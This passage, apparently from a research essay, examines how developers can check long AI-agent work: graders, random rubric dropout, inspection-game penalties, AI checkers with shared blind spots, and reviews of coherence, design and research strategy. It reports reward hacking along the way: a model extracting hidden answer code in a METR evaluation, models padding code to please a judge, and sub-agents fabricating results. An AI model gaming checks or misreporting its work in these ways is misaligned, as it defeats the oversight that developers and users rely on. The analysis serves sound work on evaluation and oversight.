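A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse model. However, the monitor used in training also counted the shortcuts, so any it missed were included in the first row.

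For web pages, a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and models learned to write more of it. The team replaced this judge with one that scored recordings of a program clicking through the page. The new judge was harder to game because the recordings showed whether the buttons worked. Test scores improved, and the code stayed about the same length.

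The third verifier was the user. The team collected engineers' replies to a coding assistant and had a model classify more than 500,000 rounds of conversation. After the opening request, 20% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on these reactions raised the success rate on a private benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Users know what they wanted, but their complaints don't cover faults they fail to notice.

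The longest tasks required writing a whole codebase from a description. The verifier was another agent that drew up a checklist of requirements and tested the code against it. At first it often read the code without running it, and sometimes it repaired bugs before grading. Clearer instructions helped, but very detailed ones made it worse. Given up to four codebases per task, the best verifier model picked the one that did best on the original project's tests in 70% of tasks.

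Training on attempts that such an evaluator approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random attempts. Training on all the attempts, about twice as many, gave 24.8. The evaluator helped a little on the kind of work where developers most need it. The team used it only to select training examples, so the result doesn't show how reliable it would be if a model trained directly on its scores for a long time.

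A grader that overlooks shortcuts also distorts measurements of progress. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how such attempts are treated.

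| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A developer whose grader missed the cheating would have arrived at the last figure, and training on that grader's scores would have reinforced the cheating.

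### Random selection as a deterrent

A fixed set of checks gives training a stable target, so a developer might vary the checks at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this with rubrics for medical and scientific questions. At each training step, they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward. They scored all attempts at the same question on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable. A stronger judge, not used in training, graded the answers every 20 steps.

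With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score on science questions ended training 21.5 points below its peak, although the training judge's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped each time, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points and averaged 57.4% over the last third of training, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric. The gain on medical questions was only about two points, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each condition had a single run.

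Random selection thus reduced the reward hacking but didn't stop it. Yang and colleagues show that, before the scores are standardised, dropping criteria doesn't change which attempts score higher on average. It mainly adds noise to advantages that depend on one criterion. A trick that fools the judge on most criteria is therefore still rewarded. Random selection hides which criteria will count, but it doesn't help the judge recognise a bad answer.

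To make faking unprofitable on average, the developer can add a penalty. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector can make only a limited number of checks and the other side decides whether to break the rules. Suppose an agent fakes 2% of the parts of a deliverable, and a checker reads 20 random ones. The checker finds a fake with probability

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

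Let G be the gain from faking that goes unnoticed and L the penalty when the checker finds it. Faking loses on average if

0.33L > 0.67G

so the penalty must be more than about twice the gain.

| Faked share of parts | Random checks | Checker sensitivity | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (one part in 400) | 20 | 100% | 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 20 | 100% | 33% | 2.0 |
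| 2% | 20 | 70% | 25% | 3.1 |
| 2% | 59 | 100% | 70% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 100% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 2% | any number | 0% | 0% | no penalty is enough |

A model in training doesn't have to calculate any of this, because behaviour that receives less reward on average than the alternatives becomes less common. In the experiment with planted triggers, a trigger that worked only half the time didn't take hold because it offered too little advantage.

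Whether an agent gains from faking depends as much on its chance of succeeding honestly as on the penalty for being caught. Suppose faked work passes unless the checker notices it, and an agent that is caught only loses its reward. Faking 2% of the parts then earns the reward 67% of the time. That is worse than honest work on an easy task that succeeds 90% of the time, but much better than honest work on a hard project that succeeds 10% of the time. The agent therefore has the most to gain from faking on the difficult projects that developers most want to train on.

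False alarms do more harm when penalties are heavy, so someone should confirm an apparent fake before the developer applies the penalty. Otherwise training may favour vague reports that give the checker little to object to.

The calculation also holds only if the agent can't predict which parts will be checked. Over thousands of attempts, training can teach the agent to exploit any pattern in the selection, such as a checker never opening the appendices. As with any spot check, the developer must also store the finished work before drawing the sample. Both conditions are easy to meet, but finding a checker who recognises the faults is much harder.

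### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

Checking thousands of attempts takes more time than experts can usually give, so most developers will use AI checkers. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors in 400 parts, and an AI checker reads everything but misses 10% of errors at random. Four errors remain. If half the errors instead come from misconceptions that the checker shares, it misses all 20 of those and two of the others, so 22 remain. Training against this checker would put pressure on the agent to avoid the other 20 errors, but not the 20 that come from shared misconceptions.

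Measurements suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They agreed substantially more often when the models were accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same base architecture. A more capable checker may therefore miss fewer errors, but the mistakes it still makes may be more like the agent's.

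Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation. For ten judges this gives about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 4.6. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

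A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of this overlap may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers. These studies mostly compare judges with each other, so they don't directly measure how often a checker shares the errors of the agent it is training.

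A developer can look for shared blind spots by having people check a random sample of the parts that the AI checker approved. The results are most informative if they are kept out of the reward. In the rubric experiments, the training judge's score kept rising after quality had peaked, and the decline appeared only in scores from judges not used in training.

Such audits can be practical. If people read 59 parts every 20 steps in a run of 600 steps, they carry out 30 audits. At the earlier rate of two and a half hours each, that takes 75 hours, whereas spending an hour checking each of 10,000 attempts would take 10,000 hours. If an audit finds new faults, the developer can stop the training or improve the checker. But each time the developer uses an audit to choose which version of the model to keep, the audit becomes a little more like a reward, and faults that the human readers miss can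 accumulate too.

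## Coherence, design and strategy: properties of the whole

A report can contradict itself, leave readers with a false impression, or address a question that wasn't worth asking, even if a checker has read every part and correctly found no fault in any of them. These are failures of whole-work properties, such as coherence, good design and sound strategy, and a reviewer who judges each part alone won't see them. The properties differ greatly in how much of the work a reviewer has to consider, and how much they have to know, to notice a failure.

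### Contradictions between parts

Suppose a 300-page report puts a factory's annual output at 40,000 tonnes on page 31 and at 52,000 tonnes on page 212. A reviewer who reads 20 pages at random has a 6.7% chance of drawing any particular page, but the chance of drawing both of these is only

(20 × 19) / (300 × 299) ≈ 0.4%

The report has 44,850 pairs of pages, and only one of them contains the contradiction.

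| Pages read at random, out of 300 | Chance of including one faulty page | Chance of including both halves of one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 59 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 150 | 50% | 25% |
| 213 | 71% | 50% |
| 285 | 95% | 90% |

A person can't realistically compare every pair. At one minute per pair, the work would take nearly 750 hours, or about four and a half months full-time.

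The reviewer is more likely to find a contradiction if they look up every other mention of whatever the sampled pages state. In the example, they then need to draw only one of the two pages, and can search the report for the factory's output to find the other. With a sample of 20 pages, the chance of finding the contradiction rises to 13%, which is higher than for a single faulty page because drawing either page is enough. However, a text search won't connect a statement that the factory ran all year with one that it closed for repairs in March.

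How often models contradict themselves depends on the model and the length of the text. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a range of models write stories from 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automated checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini compared pairs of passages that might conflict and quoted both halves of each contradiction. It found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, although the number of pairs of passages grows with the square of the length. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, a 100,000-word report would contain about five contradictions, if the trend also held for reports and for texts ten times as long. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

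The two halves of a contradiction were often far apart. For dates and places, the average distance was about 30% of the story, which would be 90 pages in the 300-page report, so a reviewer who reads one chapter closely will usually miss such errors. For unintended switches of narrator, the distance was only about 5%.

Even a full reading may not reveal contradictions. Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors and asked two professional novelists to find them. The novelists found only about 14% on average according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. The automated checker found 55%, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. But the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so the checker was compared with hurried readers. Because the checker misses some errors, models contradict themselves more often than the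 rates above suggest, perhaps 1.6 times as often if the planted errors resemble natural ones.

Models find contradictions more easily when they don't have to search a long text. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models largely missed the contradictions that a human evaluator found in full-length papers on microbes and cancer, although two models found some that the evaluator missed. The models did considerably better in isolation experiments, and the researchers concluded that they had missed contradictions because of the length of the text, not because they lacked ability or knowledge.

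Software can therefore help by bringing the relevant passages together for a person to judge. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a browser extension that highlights claims in an article that seem to conflict with the rest of Wikipedia. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension than when they worked without it and could use search engines and chatbots.

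Human work also contains contradictions. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The most common were between a figure and the text or within a single figure. Every paper in the collection has at least one inconsistency, so the collection doesn't measure how common they are, but it shows that peer-reviewed papers can easily contain them.

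A consistent report can also be wrong. *TVIR* (2026) has a model count the contradictions in an entire research report and instructs it to ignore whether the statements are true. By this measure, a report that repeats the same wrong figure on every page has no contradictions.

### Misleading accounts made of true statements

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) studied texts that mislead without stating any false event. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a model write new versions in which the same events happen in a different order. In one true account, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the misleading version, Amy goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke the violence.

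The researchers then tested whether automatic judges could tell the true summaries from the misleading ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen true summary a higher score than a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gets 50%. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, got 50.5%. The best existing judge, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, got 64.2%. It got 68.8% when the events were in nearly reverse order, but 58.6% when only a few had changed places.

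Zheng and colleagues also built a method that checks the facts one by one and then compares the order of events with the source. Its order score is

1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events)

If the misleading version puts the outing first, then the violence, then the breakup, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order and the order score is one third. The method multiplies the share of correct events by this score, so the misleading account gets 33%, while a fact-by-fact check would give it 100%. On the full test, the method reached 65.3% with GPT-4o mini, about one point more than the same model reached when it read the whole text. Checking the order made up for what splitting the text had lost, but added little more. GPT-4o mini also wrote all the misleading versions, and only small and mid-sized models judged them, so the results may not apply to the strongest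 current models.

A reviewer who knows that the order of events matters can spot-check random pairs of events. The hardest versions in the test had between 5% and 15% of their pairs in the wrong order. If the share is 10%, a random sample of 29 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one in the wrong order. But a careful liar may need to reverse only one pair, which would be one of 190 if there are 20 events.

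A report can also mislead in ways other than order. It can truthfully state that sales rose after an advertising campaign, and readers will infer that the campaign worked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats such inferences as a limit on these methods, because a claim can follow logically from the evidence and still mislead. The survey also found no criterion in the literature under which splitting a claim into simple facts preserves its truth. Misleading inferences matter less when checking arithmetic. One system in the survey, which uses a solver to check financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

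A buyer can test a report's overall impression in a few hours. One person reads only the summary and writes down their conclusions, and a reviewer compares those with the evidence in the report. In the sales example, the reader would write that the campaign raised sales, and the reviewer might find that sales had been rising just as fast before it began. This test can't reveal evidence that the agent left out.

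### Design quality

A program is well designed if people can understand it, change it and extend it without breaking something else. Ordinary tests measure little of this because they run only the current version.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared test results with a full review by its staff. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and found none that the projects could have added to their code without further work.

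Four of the 15 changes had passed all the tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the original developers. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as hard-to-read code. One didn't work correctly even though it had passed the tests.

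Most of these faults are visible in the change itself. A program can find formatting errors, and a reviewer can quickly see that a new function has no tests. The study therefore supports the claim that functional tests are too narrow more strongly than the claim that local checks fail in general. METR cautions that both projects have unusually high standards, that its estimates of repair time are rough, and that it used a basic agent.

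For its larger study, published in March 2026, METR used project maintainers as reviewers instead of its own staff. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from a model.

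The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. For example, a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes. Without this adjustment, the models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, the difference was about 24 points, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality, while others broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

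The human solutions in this sample changed only about 17 lines on average. A reviewer can read that in one sitting, so each change is part of a deliverable rather than a whole one. The maintainers contributed their knowledge of the rest of the project, including its conventions and which other code relied on the changed lines. People with such knowledge can protect the design of a large program by judging one small change at a time. But if an agent writes a new codebase from scratch, no maintainer has that knowledge yet.

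METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to the agents of late 2026. METR saw weak evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

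The 68% figure also shows that experts judge design inconsistently. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, though on average they considered these changes 90% of the way to being mergeable. A developer training a model on single verdicts like these would need many of them to average out the disagreement.

A random sample can work well for finding design faults that recur throughout a program. Suppose 40 of a program's 400 functions each contain their own code for reading dates. Every copy works, but a programmer who wants to change the date format has to edit all 40. A sample of 20 functions has a 61% chance of including at least two of the copies, and a reader who notices them will suspect there are more. The odds are much better than for the factory's output because 40 copies form 780 pairs, and the sample needs to include only one of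 them. Sampling is far less useful for finding a single bad decision, such as a database that can store only one address per customer.

### Strategic soundness

An agent may do every step of a project competently and still choose the wrong steps. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a strong but unpublished paper, then asked researchers who wrote that paper to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

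The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments.

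The agents did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the agent software. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught it each time. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1.

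| Objection | What a reviewer must compare to see it |
|---|---|
| Personality: the five traits looked hand-picked | The list of traits and the established ways of choosing them |
| Personality: the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | The description of the training data and the description of the measure |
| Personality: the new method was no better than an existing one | The main result and the reason for doing the project |
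| Detector: the agent tried a few signals, then concluded that no such signal could work | The conclusion and the list of experiments |
| Detector: the method it recommended nearly repeated earlier work | The method and two earlier papers |

A reviewer who spot-checked individual claims against the logs would probably have accepted both papers, since the numbers were reproducible and the agents disclosed the limitations at length. But an expert could have found each objection in the table without reading every line, by comparing two or three passages with each other or with existing research. This takes much less time than a full review, but the expert must know the field well enough to choose the passages and recognise the earlier work.

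The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections after seeing only the finished papers. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage. Over about 15 rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, partly because the reviews listed the most serious objections alongside many minor ones. An outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

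Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable AI reviews could serve as a training signal and lead to fast progress in research ability. Their study can't show whether AI reviews are reliable, because both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. A test would need to include good papers and check whether the AI reviewers accept them.

An expert who read only the agents' initial plans would probably have approved them. The original authors found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began soon afterwards, when the agents chose their methods. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and never tried a fundamentally different one although it had more than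 100 hours left. An expert who reviewed the main decisions after the first day could have objected in time. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this, and the agents might have ignored the expert, as they ignored some of their explicit instructions.

The evidence comes from two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. The team repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, though this agent found and used real data, while the first had relied mainly on artificial changes. The team plans to test newer models. The study was small partly because experts needed days to grade a paper in depth. Developers face the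 same bottleneck when they train agents on such work.

Less thorough expert review would not have been a good substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Cheap checks aimed at the whole

People can often judge a deliverable by using it, without reading much of it. A spot check would probably miss the wrong sign in the trading program, but running the program on past market data might reveal it within minutes, because the program would lose money. If the error affects 5% of trading days, a test on 59 random days has a 95% chance of including at least one affected day. The formula is the same as for sampling parts, but the error rate is now the share of situations in which the fault matters,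 not the share of functions that contain it.

This helps find a fatal error only if the error shows up in ordinary use. An error that matters on one trading day in 2,500, or about once in ten years, would take about 7,500 random days to find with the same confidence. A tester can do better by including unusual situations, such as a market crash, but has to think of them first. Good results on past data also don't guarantee that the program's strategy will make money.

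Agents do better at building products than at research partly because people can test a product by using it from end to end. Kirgis and colleagues report that a similar agent in their earlier work built and released an iOS app without human help. A tester can open an app and try its features, and a single timed run would have shown that Claude's C compiler was extremely slow. There is no comparable test of whether a research paper's question was worth asking.

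Interface tests check whether components work together. A simulated flight with a known path, using both the ground program and the navigation software, could have revealed the mismatch of units that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. The number of tests is manageable if most components use only a few others. A system of 300 components has 44,850 pairs, but if each component uses five others, it has at most 1,500 connections to test. A computer can usually list these connections from the code, but it can't do the same for a report, where any page may depend on any other.

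To find out whether a program is easy to maintain, a buyer could ask a programmer who has never seen it to make three typical changes. The buyer would then check how long the changes took, how many files the programmer had to edit, and whether anything else broke. This might take a day, whereas reading the whole codebase would take weeks. How useful the test is depends on how closely the changes resemble those the program will need later.

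For research and other open-ended projects, an expert can review the main decisions. If a project has ten of them and each takes 20 minutes to assess, the review takes a little over three hours, compared with the 17 hours assumed for reading the full output of a month-long task. The expert needs a complete list of decisions, but an agent may not realise that it made a decision if it never considered an alternative. Logs kept by separate software help because they record what the agent tried and when it stopped.

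| Property | A relatively cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent figures, names and dates | Software gathers all mentions, and a person judges the conflicts | Contradictions in meaning that share no words |
| Components that fit together | Tests of each connection | Conditions the tests leave out |
| A working product | End-to-end use | Faults that appear only in rare situations |
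| Ease of maintenance | A newcomer makes a few typical changes | Needs that nobody foresaw |
| A fair overall impression | A reader's conclusions from the summary, compared with the evidence | Evidence missing from the report |
| Sensible research choices | An expert reviews the main decisions and conclusions | Decisions missing from the record |
| Balance and unity of a long argument | None; an expert has to read the whole | Small errors of detail |
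| Value of a research direction or business strategy | None; someone has to wait for results | Results that depend on luck |

Balance is hard to judge from a selection because it depends on how all the parts of the work relate to each other. A 300-page policy report may treat each piece of evidence accurately but spend 80 pages on a minor risk and two on a major one. A table of contents would reveal that imbalance, but it wouldn't reveal that a report describes weak studies confidently and strong ones cautiously. The expert has to read the whole report to judge its balance, but should leave contradictory dates to software, since people reading quickly seem to miss most of them.

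Even an expert who reads everything can only predict whether a strategy will succeed. For a single project, the buyer can limit the risk by starting with a small trial, such as testing the strategy in one shop before using it across a whole chain. A developer training a model would need results from thousands of attempts and can't run a trial for each. The developer could use experts' predictions instead, but the model would then learn to propose strategies that experts find promising, whether or not they work.
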